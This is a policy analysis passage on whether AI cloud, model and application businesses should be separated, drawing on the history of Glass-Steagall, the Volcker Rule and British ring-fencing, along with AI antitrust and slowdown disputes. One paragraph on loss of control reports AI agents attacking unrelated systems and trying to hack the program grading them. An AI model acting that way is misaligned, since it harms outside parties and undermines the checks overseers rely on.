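The left side is what the provider gains by drawing users away from rivals. It grows with α, the share of an application's quality that comes from the provider's service, and with m, the provider's profit margin on its own application. S is that application's market share and s is each rival's. The right side is the access revenue the provider loses when worse service drives rivals away. Here p is the price of access, r is the chance that a rival enters, η measures how strongly entry responds to service quality, and q is the quality rivals receive.

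If the provider has no application, m and S are zero, so the left side is zero and the provider has no reason to favour anyone. This is a formal version of Khan's case for separation. But the Vanderbilt plan and the Sanders bill would both let a model company keep its applications, so neither would prevent the favouritism Besanson describes. Only the Vanderbilt plan would help one layer down, by separating cloud companies from the labs that compete with their customers.

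Besanson applies the formula to real companies, measuring service quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimates the gap between a company's own service and its rivals' at about 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI. The gap is only 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer chatbot, because about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and developers it would not want to alienate. Anthropic's incentive to favour its own product is stronger in programming tools, where Claude Code competes with products such as Cursor that run on Anthropic's models. Besanson found no public evidence of favouritism there as of April 2026.

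These numbers deserve little weight. Besanson calls them a comparative ranking, not measurements, and several inputs are judgements. The model has only one provider, while the real market has at least three big ones, and software that makes it easy to switch between them would weaken the incentive. The figures also don't follow from the paper's formula, which can't produce a gap much above 0.05 with the paper's inputs for Google, whatever Google's market share.

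Besanson also considers a company that keeps its best model from most customers. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about twelve partners, while other customers got the less capable Claude Opus 4.7. That could put the excluded companies at a disadvantage. But Mythos was unusually good at cybersecurity tasks, and Besanson accepts that a restricted release can be better for society when a model is dangerous. A strict equal-access rule would therefore forbid a sensible precaution. An exception for safety would allow it, but would also give companies a reason to call every restriction a safety measure.

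A second economic model is more favourable to integration. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) describes a developer that licenses its AI model to a separate company, the deployer, which adapts it for users. Adapting that model becomes cheaper as the deployer gains experience. In a second period, a rival developer appears and the deployer can switch.

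If the developer and deployer merge, the licence fee between them disappears, so the merged firm invests more in adaptation. But it is also committed to its own model, even when the rival's might be cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues find that the merger raises profits and leaves consumers better off when experience with one model is valuable enough. When it isn't, the merger can lower profits and leave consumers worse off. Their main comparison assumes that the merged firm never uses a rival's model. Real ties can be looser. For example, Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, but its Copilot assistant offers Anthropic's Claude.

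According to the same paper, a conduct rule can leave society worse off if it makes the developer share everything that would help others adapt its model. The deployer can then switch to a rival more easily, so the developer may give up on keeping the deployer as a customer and charge a high fee while it can. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so their results can't show whether integration speeds up the race or improves safety research.

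### Political power

Narechania and Sitaraman list political and national-security harms among the consequences of an unregulated AI oligopoly. A very rich company can spend heavily on lobbying, and if it also owns a search engine or social network, it influences what voters read. A government that relies on one company's models for defence or tax collection will hesitate to punish it.

Separation would help most with control over what people read, because a search company and an AI company with different owners might have different interests. It would do less about wealth, since Anthropic was worth over $1 trillion at the offer price and owns almost nothing that the three plans would make it sell. Labs with different owners also lobby together when they want the same thing, as several did over antitrust law in the autumn of 2026.

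### Misuse and loss of control

Ownership plays a much smaller part in the two most serious risks. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei has an interest in persuading people that good developers make AI safe, but a change of shareholders alone seems unlikely to improve any of these things.

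His main example of lost control is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The agents could have done this even if OpenAI had rented every server from an independent cloud company. Testing before release would not necessarily prevent such an incident either, since a lab can lose control of a model it has never released. Rules to address this risk would have to cover training and internal use, for instance by requiring the lab to monitor its agents, secure its systems and let outside evaluators work inside the company. Some governments already require AI developers to do some testing and reporting.

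Separation might help a little by changing cloud companies' incentives. A cloud company with no shares in a lab has less to lose by reporting suspicious activity or cutting the lab off, though it would still want to keep a lab with a large contract as a customer. The cloud company that Narechania and Sitaraman describe, which would sell to anyone for any purpose like an electric utility, might not have the right to cut anyone off.

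Separation could also weaken security. A lab that owns its data centres controls who can get near the files that contain its model, while a lab that rents has to trust another company's staff and physical security. The Vanderbilt and Jayapal plans would make every lab rent. Anthropic already rents much of its computing, so this objection is hardly decisive, but a separation law would need to set security standards for the companies that own the data centres.

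### The industry's case for integration

Technology companies say that competition already does much of what separation is meant to do. *Two Rulings, One Lesson* (2026), from the industry trade association CCIA, points out that ChatGPT did not exist when the Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and argues that innovation is speeding up and making many markets highly dynamic. Market shares among labs give this some support. Anthropic's share of business use of AI models through software access rose from about 12% in 2023 to 32%, ahead of OpenAI and Google, according to Besanson.

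But the lower layers have changed much less. Nvidia still dominates chips, and the same three companies dominate cloud computing. Anthropic overtook OpenAI while relying on Amazon and Google for money and servers, so its success is evidence both that model developers compete and that they depend on suppliers. Narechania and Sitaraman also argue that parts of the AI supply chain are stable enough to regulate now, and that the current structure may hold back innovation.

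Integration also helps fund research. Alphabet can support years of unprofitable work with its advertising income, and Amazon began lending money to Anthropic in 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller. Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks. A ban on supplier investment in 2023 might have left Anthropic with less money for that work.

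Separation would also have left Anthropic with less money for building powerful models. No rule obliges a lab to spend a supplier's money on safety, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A government that wants more safety research can pay for it directly or require labs to do it. Either would be more reliable than hoping that a cloud company's investment is spent on it.

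### Many labs or few

If separation made it easier to start a lab, there might be more labs, and each could cause a disaster. Suppose each lab independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance of at least one disaster a year is then about 3.9% with four labs and about 9.6% with ten.

The weak point in this sum is the assumption that each lab's yearly risk stays at 1% however many labs there are. Ten labs might race harder than four, which would raise the risk from each. Or a lone lab might become careless, because dissatisfied customers and worried employees would have nowhere else to go. If its yearly risk rose to 10%, it would be about as dangerous as ten labs at 1% each.

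Europe's top antitrust enforcer said that competition in AI reduces risk, and also raised the need to regulate AI companies, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Amodei describes one way competition could reduce risk. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He adds that the effect is stronger when Anthropic is in the lead, though this is one executive's account of his own company's influence.

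The opposing worry is that competition will lead labs to neglect safety, and that fear of antitrust law will stop them from cooperating. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks. A few large labs can arrange these things more easily than many small ones, and a regulator can place evaluators inside four companies more easily than inside forty. But a government can shut down one of forty labs without much trouble, whereas its threat to shut down one of two is hard to believe if its own agencies use both.

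The three separation plans would not settle this, because they split the layers of a company apart. Google would still have one lab after losing its data centres. The later effects are uncertain, because neutral cloud companies would make it easier for new labs to start, but the end of supplier investment would make it harder for them to grow.

Google is a large shareholder in Anthropic, so when a customer switches from Claude to Gemini, Google loses a little on its shares. Economists worry that such holdings soften competition. Someone who thinks labs are racing too fast might welcome softer competition, and on that view forcing Google to sell its shares would make the race slightly worse. The effect is probably small, because Google earns far more from winning the customer than it loses on the shares.

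### The dispute over slowing down together

A deliberate agreement to slow down would affect the race much more than shared shareholders do, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety is not obviously a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

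In 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in AI development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent it. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies then signed an open letter on "pacing the frontier", which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

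In a September essay, Amodei proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that some of this coordination would be legally challenging and need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the company would not wait for an antitrust waiver. Within days, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, using the companies' public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Scripps News, 2026), the plaintiffs claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

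AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration accused them of "moat-digging", meaning that the leading labs wanted to protect their lead from competitors. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

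Whether a slowdown would shield the leading labs from competition depends on its terms. If those labs set safety standards that only rich companies could meet, or agreed not to undercut each other, newcomers would suffer. If they limited only the most capable models, smaller labs could catch up. According to a defence of Anthropic's position archived by The Code, a newsletter, the company prefers limits on only the most capable models, and a California safety law it supported exempts companies below $500 million. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about competition as far as the published proposals go, but a broad antitrust exemption would also protect whatever the labs later agreed in private. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it.

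Critics of monopoly were no more sympathetic to the request than the administration was. Hanley and Rao (2026), two writers associated with the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They propose a structure for AI safety talks to use until "real leadership arrives in Washington", so they treat the talks as a stopgap that a later government would replace. Lawyers usually tell competitors who meet not to discuss prices or launch dates, and a slowdown is largely an agreement about launch dates. Without an exemption, labs could therefore safely discuss how to test a model, but hardly when to release one.

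Several lawyers think existing law leaves enough room for the safety work. Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs can already do more together than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but wanted agency guidance. One said industries have a long history of using safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

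Such a letter would in principle be quick to obtain, but it would not bind the next administration or stop consumers from suing, as they did in September. One panellist preferred guidance to a statute because an agency can withdraw guidance that is no longer useful, but that also makes it a poor basis for a pause that might have to last for years. A statutory exemption could block private lawsuits and would be much harder to undo. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests modelling one on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. An exemption of that kind would be far narrower than permission to slow down, and so easier to defend.

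Congress could avoid most of the problem by setting the limits itself. Amodei's November essay outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Labs that obeyed a federal speed limit would be following the law rather than making a private agreement with competitors. The limit would also bind labs that refused to join a voluntary pact, and voters could hold legislators responsible if it was badly designed.

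## The Glass-Steagall Act, 1933 to 1999

Even when Congress writes a limit into law, an agency has to interpret that law and may gradually weaken it. The Glass-Steagall Act, whose name Ramzanali borrowed for the Vanderbilt plan, separated ordinary banks from the securities business in 1933. Congress repealed the act's ban on common ownership in 1999, but by then the Federal Reserve (the Fed) had been letting banks' sister companies back into securities for twelve years.

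### What Congress forbade

Commercial banks take deposits and make loans. Investment banks help companies raise money by underwriting securities, which means buying a company's new shares or bonds and reselling them to investors. In the 1920s many large banks did both, often through an affiliate, a separate company under the same ownership.

After the crash of 1929, a Senate committee investigated these affiliates, with Ferdinand Pecora as its chief counsel. The committee reported that banks had used them to speculate in the banks' own stock. When depositors asked for impartial investment advice, some banks sent them to the affiliate, which sold them securities it wanted to get rid of.

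Senator Carter Glass, a former Treasury secretary, also wanted banks to lend to industry, commerce and agriculture instead of financing speculation, according to Maues's *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)*. Representative Henry Steagall supported the bill once Glass had accepted deposit insurance, which small rural banks wanted. Hardly anyone objected to the separation in 1933, but the insurance was controversial, and President Franklin Roosevelt threatened a veto over it before signing the bill that June.

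Four sections of the act made up the separation, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* sets out:

- Section 16 limited national banks to "the business of banking" and kept them from underwriting or trading most securities, with an exception for government bonds.
- Section 20 barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from affiliating with any company "engaged principally" in the securities business.
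- Section 21 made it illegal for one firm both to take deposits and to do investment banking.
- Section 32 barred those banks from sharing directors with securities firms.

Sections 16 and 21 limited what a single firm could do, while sections 20 and 32 barred a bank and a securities firm from having the same owner or directors.

The act gave banks a year to choose between deposit banking and the securities business. J.P. Morgan & Co., which had prospered in both, kept its deposits and loans under John Pierpont Morgan Jr. Several of its partners and employees left to found a securities firm, Morgan Stanley, with its own board and managers. The act did not limit the size of either firm, and it allowed them to serve the same customers, so together they could still do everything the old firm had done.

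### How regulators let banks back in

The separation became expensive for banks when inflation rose in the 1960s and 1970s. The 1933 law also capped the interest they could pay on deposits, so savers moved their money to funds run by securities firms. Large companies found they could borrow more cheaply by selling short-term debt, called commercial paper, directly to investors. Banks asked their regulators for permission to compete.

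A 1971 Supreme Court ruling against the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, helped regulators loosen the Glass-Steagall Act's limits on banks. The Comptroller had allowed banks to offer something very like a mutual fund, and the court rejected this because the Comptroller had not explained how the Act permitted it. But the court added that judges should give great weight to an agency's reasonable interpretation of a law it enforces. Regulators then wrote a long legal justification for each new permission they gave banks, and the courts upheld most of the permissions. The Comptroller later approved discount brokerage and trading in many kinds of derivatives.

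Section 20 barred banks from having affiliates "engaged principally" in securities, which the Fed read as allowing affiliates that did a limited amount of securities business. In April 1987 it voted three to two, with its chairman, Paul Volcker, dissenting, to let Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust underwrite commercial paper and certain bonds through subsidiaries. Each subsidiary could earn no more than 5% of its revenue from securities that the bank itself could not handle.

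The cap was looser than it looked, because revenue from government bonds counted towards a subsidiary's total revenue but not towards the 5% limit. Suppose a subsidiary earned $900 million from government bonds and other permitted business. A 5% cap would let it earn about $47 million from restricted business, a 10% cap $100 million, and a 25% cap $300 million. A bank could also raise its allowance by moving more government-bond trading into the subsidiary.

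Congress was already debating reform that June (Jackson, *Glass-Steagall Act*, 1987). In August it froze new securities powers for banks until March 1988, then let the freeze expire. The Fed raised the cap to 10% in 1989 and began to let subsidiaries underwrite corporate bonds. In 1990 it let J.P. Morgan underwrite shares. Some of the bank's partners had left to found Morgan Stanley so that they could continue in that business.

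By the mid-1990s the most active subsidiaries were close to the 10% limit, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers*. They had won a significant part of the bond underwriting market but little of the more lucrative stock underwriting. After Congress again failed to repeal the act, the Fed eased the restrictions itself. It raised the limit to 25% in December 1996 and removed most of the barriers between the subsidiaries and their parent companies the next year. It had approved at least 41 of these subsidiaries by the time Congress acted.

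### The Citicorp merger and the repeal

In April 1998 Citicorp announced a merger with Travelers, an insurance group that owned the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 barred a bank's owner from underwriting most insurance, but it gave new bank owners two years to sell any forbidden business, and the Fed could extend this to five. The Fed approved the merger that September, which in effect let Citigroup operate while its executives lobbied for a change in the law. If Congress had done nothing, regulators would have had to make one of the world's largest financial companies sell much of its insurance business.

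Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act fourteen months later, by 90 votes to 8 in the Senate and 362 to 57 in the House. The act replaced structural separation with functional separation. It repealed sections 20 and 32 and allowed one parent company to own banks, securities firms and insurers. Sections 16 and 21 remain in force in amended form. A bank still cannot underwrite a company's shares, but its sister company can, and federal law limits dealings between the two.

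| Year | Step | Who took it | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Separation becomes law | Congress | Roosevelt (Democrat) |
| 1971 | Judges told to respect agencies' interpretations | Supreme Court | Nixon (Republican) |
| 1987 | Securities subsidiaries, 5% cap | Fed | Reagan (Republican) |
| 1989 | Cap raised to 10% | Fed | George H. W. Bush (Republican) |
| 1996 | Cap raised to 25% | Fed | Clinton (Democrat) |
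| 1998 | Citicorp and Travelers merge | Fed | Clinton (Democrat) |
| 1999 | Sections 20 and 32 repealed | Congress, under Republican control | Clinton (Democrat) |

Political turnover explains little of this. The separation lost its force under a stable group of regulators who no longer believed in it. The Fed's governors serve terms of up to fourteen years, and Alan Greenspan, who favoured repeal, was chairman for every step from 1989 on. The Fed raised the cap once under a Republican president and once under a Democrat, and large majorities of both parties voted for repeal.

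If Congress had written a percentage into section 20, the Fed could not have raised it. Raising a limit by reinterpreting an unclear statute would also be harder today, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of such statutes. An agency can still change a figure when Congress expressly lets it, as the Sanders bill would let the Treasury adjust the bill's threshold for AI models.

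### Whether banks had cheated investors

Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, tested the accusation that banks had fooled the public into buying bad securities. A bank might be tempted to do this when a company that owed it money seemed to be in financial trouble, because it could sell the company's bonds to the public and have the loan repaid from the proceeds.

They took industrial bonds issued in the first quarter of each year from 1921 to 1929 and paired each bond underwritten by a commercial bank's affiliate with a similar one underwritten by an independent investment bank. The bonds in each pair had the same credit rating, were of similar size and maturity, and came out within six months of each other. Across the 121 pairs, 32% of the bonds underwritten by investment banks had defaulted by the end of 1940, against 23% of those underwritten by commercial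 banks' affiliates. Measured by value, the gap was wider, at about 28% against 11%.

The difference was largest among low-rated bonds, where investors knew least and a dishonest bank could most easily mislead them. Kroszner and Rajan concluded that investors understood the conflict of interest, so banks had to offer them good securities. Banks may also have picked sounder companies in ways the ratings did not capture, but that would hardly suggest they misled investors.

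The Senate committee focused mostly on the affiliates of two banks, National City and Chase, whose securities defaulted significantly more often than those of other banks. Michel (2016), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues in *The Glass–Steagall Act* that Congress had very little evidence for the separation when it passed the law.

However, the comparison of defaults addresses only one of the arguments from 1933. Glass also worried that banks would lend too much to speculators, and that stock market losses would bring down the banks that held people's savings, which could happen even to a bank that sold bonds honestly.

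Later evidence is less favorable to the banks. European Central Bank researchers studied about 4,000 corporate debt securities from the years when the Fed was loosening its limits. Securities underwritten by commercial banks' subsidiaries were more likely to default than those underwritten by investment houses, especially in the first years after the subsidiaries entered the market. The Congressional Research Service reports that the researchers found no sign of the self-dealing Pecora had described. The banks seem to have underestimated risk because they were trying to win customers from established firms. If so, the danger came mostly from the banks being new to the market, and a new investment bank with no deposits might have taken the same risks.

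In a second study, *Organization Structure and Credibility*, Kroszner and Rajan (1995) found that banks of the 1920s got better prices for securities when they kept underwriting at a distance from lending. This gives some support to functional separation within a company, although they also thought the market might push banks to adopt it without a law.

### The dispute over 2008

Less than nine years after the repeal, the United States had its worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, argued in 2013 that repeal was partly to blame because it brought the aggressive culture of securities trading into banks that the government protects. Citigroup, the obvious example, lost heavily on mortgage securities that its investment-banking arm had put together, and the Treasury had to put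 $45 billion into it.

The Congressional Research Service thinks the 1999 repeal was probably not the main cause of the 2008 financial crisis. Banks lost heavily on ordinary mortgages, which the Glass-Steagall Act had always allowed them to hold. Section 16, which limits how many privately issued mortgage securities a bank may buy, was in force throughout the boom. No part of the 1933 law would have stopped lenders that took no deposits from making bad mortgages and selling them to investment banks, which packaged them for pension funds.

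Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the firms that collapsed, were investment banks that had not combined with a large commercial bank. The old law could have made matters worse, because it would have prevented the commercial bank JPMorgan from taking over Bear Stearns in 2008.

Comparisons over time and between countries do not settle whether separation made banks safer. Bank runs became much rarer after 1933, but the same law created deposit insurance, which is a more direct reason for depositors to stay calm. Canada never separated its banks in this way, and it had fewer banking problems than the United States in both the 1930s and 2008.

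The timing also weakens the claim that the 1999 vote caused the crisis, because banks' affiliates were already underwriting bonds and shares by then. If the Fed's permissions contributed to the losses, much of the blame belongs to decisions it made between 1987 and 1997. The repeal probably enlarged a few banks' losses in a crisis that would have happened anyway.

### Attempts to restore it

After the crisis, Congress restricted banks' trading on their own account instead of separating commercial and investment banking again. Legislators from both parties, including the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican John McCain, sponsored the 21st Century Glass-Steagall Act of 2015, which would have restored the separation. Both parties' 2016 election platforms also promised to restore it, as McDonald (2016) notes in a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute. Donald Trump won that election,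 but in May 2017 his Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told senators that the administration did not support separating commercial from investment banks.

All the bills to restore the act have stalled. The two main 2015 bills would have separated commercial and investment banking in different ways, and neither would have re-enacted the original text, so supporters had to agree on what restoring the act would mean.

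Restoring the separation would also be harder than repealing it was, because the repeal only allowed companies to combine, while a new act would force them apart after years of mergers. JPMorgan, for instance, would have to sell its investment bank. The difficulty of passing legislation helped keep sections 20 and 32 on the books while the Fed weakened them, and since 1999 the same difficulty has helped keep them repealed.

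### The separation of banking from commerce

The Bank Holding Company Act, which Congress passed in 1956 under Republican President Dwight Eisenhower, has lasted much better. A company that controls a bank must register with the Fed and may not own most other kinds of business. A car maker, for example, cannot usually buy an ordinary bank.

The original law let a company own other businesses if they were "closely related" to banking. The Fed interpreted that phrase broadly for services that resembled finance, but it could hardly have extended it to supermarkets. Even the 1995 Supreme Court decision that confirmed banks' wider powers suggested that a general travel agency might go too far.

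Congress has mostly strengthened the rule separating banking from commerce. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 applied only to companies that owned two or more banks, and Congress extended it to companies that owned one in 1970. In 1987 Congress closed a loophole that had let companies own banks that fell outside the legal definition of a bank. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let banks combine with securities firms and insurers, but it kept banking separate from commerce and stopped commercial companies from buying savings institutions.

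Both separations were structural and set by statute, so neither feature explains why only one survived. Large banks spent decades trying to escape the Glass-Steagall Act, whereas banks of all sizes benefit from the law that keeps Walmart from competing with them. Industry support seems to have mattered more here than the wording of either law, though two cases cannot prove that it is decisive.

### The industrial bank exception

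The Bank Holding Company Act has one important exception, for state-chartered lenders called industrial banks or industrial loan companies. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models* (2026) explains the conditions. On 5 March 1987, the bank's state must have required such lenders to have federal deposit insurance or been considering a law to require it. The bank must also either have no more than $100 million in assets or not accept demand deposits, the legal category that includes ordinary checking accounts. It may offer other accounts that work in much the same way. Most recent applicants have chosen Utah.

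A company can own such a bank without becoming a bank holding company, so it can keep its factories or shops, but it must accept conduct rules. The FDIC may examine the parent company, which must support the bank's capital and may choose fewer than half of the bank's directors. The bank needs the FDIC's approval before it buys important services from its parent. When the FDIC approved such banks in 2008, it also limited the parent's other activities, but its current rules do not.

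The FDIC can open or close the exception without a change in the statute, because every new industrial bank needs deposit insurance. Walmart applied in 2005, and competitors and banks objected. The FDIC delayed its decisions and then stopped considering applications from companies outside finance. It approved no new industrial banks from 2008 until 2020, when it approved two under Donald Trump. It approved one under Joe Biden, in June 2024, and proposed stricter rules for parent companies two months later.

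The FDIC (2025) withdrew that proposal in July 2025, after Trump returned to office. Its board also voted unanimously to ask the public how it should judge applications, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Aims to Ease Process for Automakers, Retailers to Form Banks* (2025). In January 2026 the FDIC conditionally approved banks for Ford and General Motors, and by June it had added the car maker Stellantis and the investment firm Edward Jones.

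The approvals come with heavy conditions. Ford's bank must start with $1.5 billion of capital, and the FDIC (2026) requires Stellantis's bank to keep capital of at least 15% of its assets. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Nissan pulls ILC application* that Nissan withdrew its application in August after reviewing the plan's scope, timing and requirements in a difficult financial year.

A week after the Ford and General Motors approvals, Senators John Kennedy, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, reintroduced a bill to close the exception (Office of Senator John Kennedy, *Kennedy, Kim reintroduce bill to close “shadow banking” loophole*, 2026). The bill would put the owners of industrial banks under the same Fed supervision as the owners of other banks. Kennedy had introduced an earlier version with the Democrat Sherrod Brown, and ICBA (2024), which represents community banks, supported it. That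 version expired with the last Congress.

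## The Volcker Rule and Britain's ring-fenced banks

After the 2008 crisis, the United States and Britain both let banks keep their investment banking businesses. Congress banned proprietary trading, while the British Parliament allowed it as long as ordinary people's deposits sat in a protected subsidiary. Both laws are still in force, but officials and legislators have changed many of the definitions and thresholds that decide which banks and trades are covered.

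### Telling speculation from service

Paul Volcker voted in 1987 against the Fed's first approvals of securities subsidiaries for banking groups. In January 2010 he won President Barack Obama's backing for a ban on speculation by banks, and that July Congress put it into section 619 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The Volcker Rule bars banks with insured deposits, and any company in the same group, from proprietary trading, which means buying and selling securities or derivatives for their own short-term profit. It also bars them from owning hedge funds or private equity funds, except for stakes of up to 3% of each fund that together total no more than 3% of the bank's core capital.

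Regulators can check the limit on funds largely from a list of what the bank owns. The trading ban is harder to check because it depends on why a trader bought something. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, complained that a trader would need a lawyer and a psychiatrist to establish the trader's intent. Suppose a bank buys bonds with a face value of $20 million from a pension fund at 99 cents on the dollar and sells them nine days later at 99.5 cents, earning $100,000. If it bought them to serve the pension fund, it was market-making, which the law allows because investors need someone who will trade when they want to. If it bought them because it expected the price to rise, it was speculating, but the records could be identical in both cases.

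Congress permitted market-making "designed not to exceed the reasonably expected near term demands" of customers, and left five agencies to define that limit. They took until December 2013, and the rule and its explanation ran to more than 900 pages. The agencies presumed that a bank was trading on its own account if it held a position for less than 60 days. A bank that called itself a market-maker had to justify its stock of securities by analysing past customer demand. The largest banks also had to report figures such as how long they held securities and how much of their trading was with customers.

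In 2012, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on derivatives that it had first described as a hedge, meaning a trade that offsets a risk the bank already has. The loss was a good argument for a strict rule, and the final version therefore required a hedge to reduce a specific, identifiable risk.

### The revisions of 2018 to 2020

Congress has significantly changed section 619 only once, in May 2018, when it exempted banks with no more than $10 billion of assets, as long as trading made up no more than 5% of those assets. The Senate passed the bill 67 to 31, with 17 yes votes from the Democratic side. Small banks did little speculative trading anyway, so the exemption mainly spared them paperwork.

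The agencies made the changes that mattered to big banks. A few days after the exemption became law, they began proposing revisions that would keep the core restrictions but drop the test of a bank's intent, according to Sidley's *Volcker Rule Changes Proposed by U.S. Federal Agencies* (2018). WilmerHale's *Financial Regulators Issue Proposed Rulemaking Revising Volcker Rule Restrictions and Compliance Requirements* (2018) reports nearly 350 questions and requests for comment in the proposal.

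The agencies' first attempt at a new definition was meant to soften the rule but might have made it stricter. It relied on how a bank recorded a position in its accounts, and bankers warned that it could cover the safe assets they kept for emergencies. Risk.net's *Regulators rethink Volcker overhaul to solve accounting glitch* reported that the agencies were considering starting again because of this problem. They dropped the accounting test from the final version in 2019.

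That version reversed the 60-day presumption, so a position held for 60 days or longer now counts as outside the ban unless the regulator shows otherwise. It also presumes that market-making is legitimate if the bank stays within its internal risk limits. The bank must design those limits around customer demand, and a supervisor can challenge them, but the bank no longer has to prove first that its market-making is legitimate. A hedge no longer has to "demonstrably" reduce a risk.

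The agencies also sorted banks by the size of their trading business. Their 2018 proposal presumed that banks with less than $1 billion of trading assets and liabilities were complying, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Issue Volcker Rule Overhaul Proposal* (2018), and the final version kept that threshold. The final version raised the threshold for the heaviest compliance duties from the proposed $10 billion to $20 billion. GlobalCapital's *Volcker rule undergoes slimming regime* also gives the $20 billion figure.

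The limit on funds also had a definition problem, because Congress had identified hedge funds and private equity funds by two legal exemptions that many other investment vehicles also rely on. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Propose Regulatory Reforms to Volcker Rule's 'Covered Funds' Provisions* (2020) describes a plan to exclude funds that make loans, among others. The final rule that June also excluded venture capital funds, so a bank may now own far more than 3% of one, even though Congress did not amend the limit.

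Joe Biden's appointees, including Martin Gruenberg, left all of this in place. Gruenberg had voted against the 2019 revision as an FDIC board member and then led the agency for most of Biden's term. Any reversal would have required five agencies to agree on a text, and they were busy with a long fight over bank capital. The slow procedure that protects a strict rule from a hostile government also protected the looser one.

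Trump's return in 2025 has not obviously changed the Volcker Rule much either. PolicyRisk, a minor source, reports in *Banks Face Renewed Trading Report Requirements* (2026) that the Comptroller of the Currency was asking for comments in February 2026 on renewing the rule's reporting requirements. PolicyRisk still lists both bans as current law.

### Bonds that everyone wants to sell

Bao, O'Hara and Zhou (2018), in *The Volcker Rule and corporate bond market making in times of stress*, tested the banks' warning that the rule would make bonds harder to trade. They looked at corporate bonds that rating agencies had just cut from investment grade to "junk". Many insurers and funds have to sell such bonds quickly, which is when they most need a dealer willing to buy. Using data from 2006 to early 2016, the researchers measured how far trades moved the prices of these bonds relative to similar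 ones, and compared dealers covered by the rule with dealers outside it.

In the two years after the Volcker Rule took effect in April 2014, liquidity worsened after a bond downgrade by about as much as it had during the 2007–09 crisis. Dealers covered by the rule bought fewer bonds for their own inventory. Other dealers bought more, but not enough to make up the difference. New capital rules introduced in the same period could have had a similar effect, but dealers that those rules did not constrain also bought less.

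This is fairly strong evidence that the rule harmed one part of the market in times of stress. The study did not measure the benefit, which would be the losses banks avoided by not speculating. It also cannot show the effect of the 2019 revision, because its data end three years earlier.

### Britain's fence

The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that took office in May 2010 asked the economist John Vickers to lead an Independent Commission on Banking. The commission considered breaking banks up completely, but in September 2011 it recommended ring-fencing because it expected this to achieve much of the benefit at a lower cost. Parliament wrote the scheme into law in 2013.

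Deposits from individuals and small businesses must be held inside the ring-fence, in a company with its own board and capital. Most trading in securities and most lending to other financial firms must stay outside. Mortgages and loans to ordinary companies can go on either side, so banks had considerable choice. Lloyds put almost everything inside, while Barclays moved its British retail customers into a new company and left its investment bank in the old one. The ring-fenced bank may deal with the rest of its group only on the terms it would offer an unrelated company.

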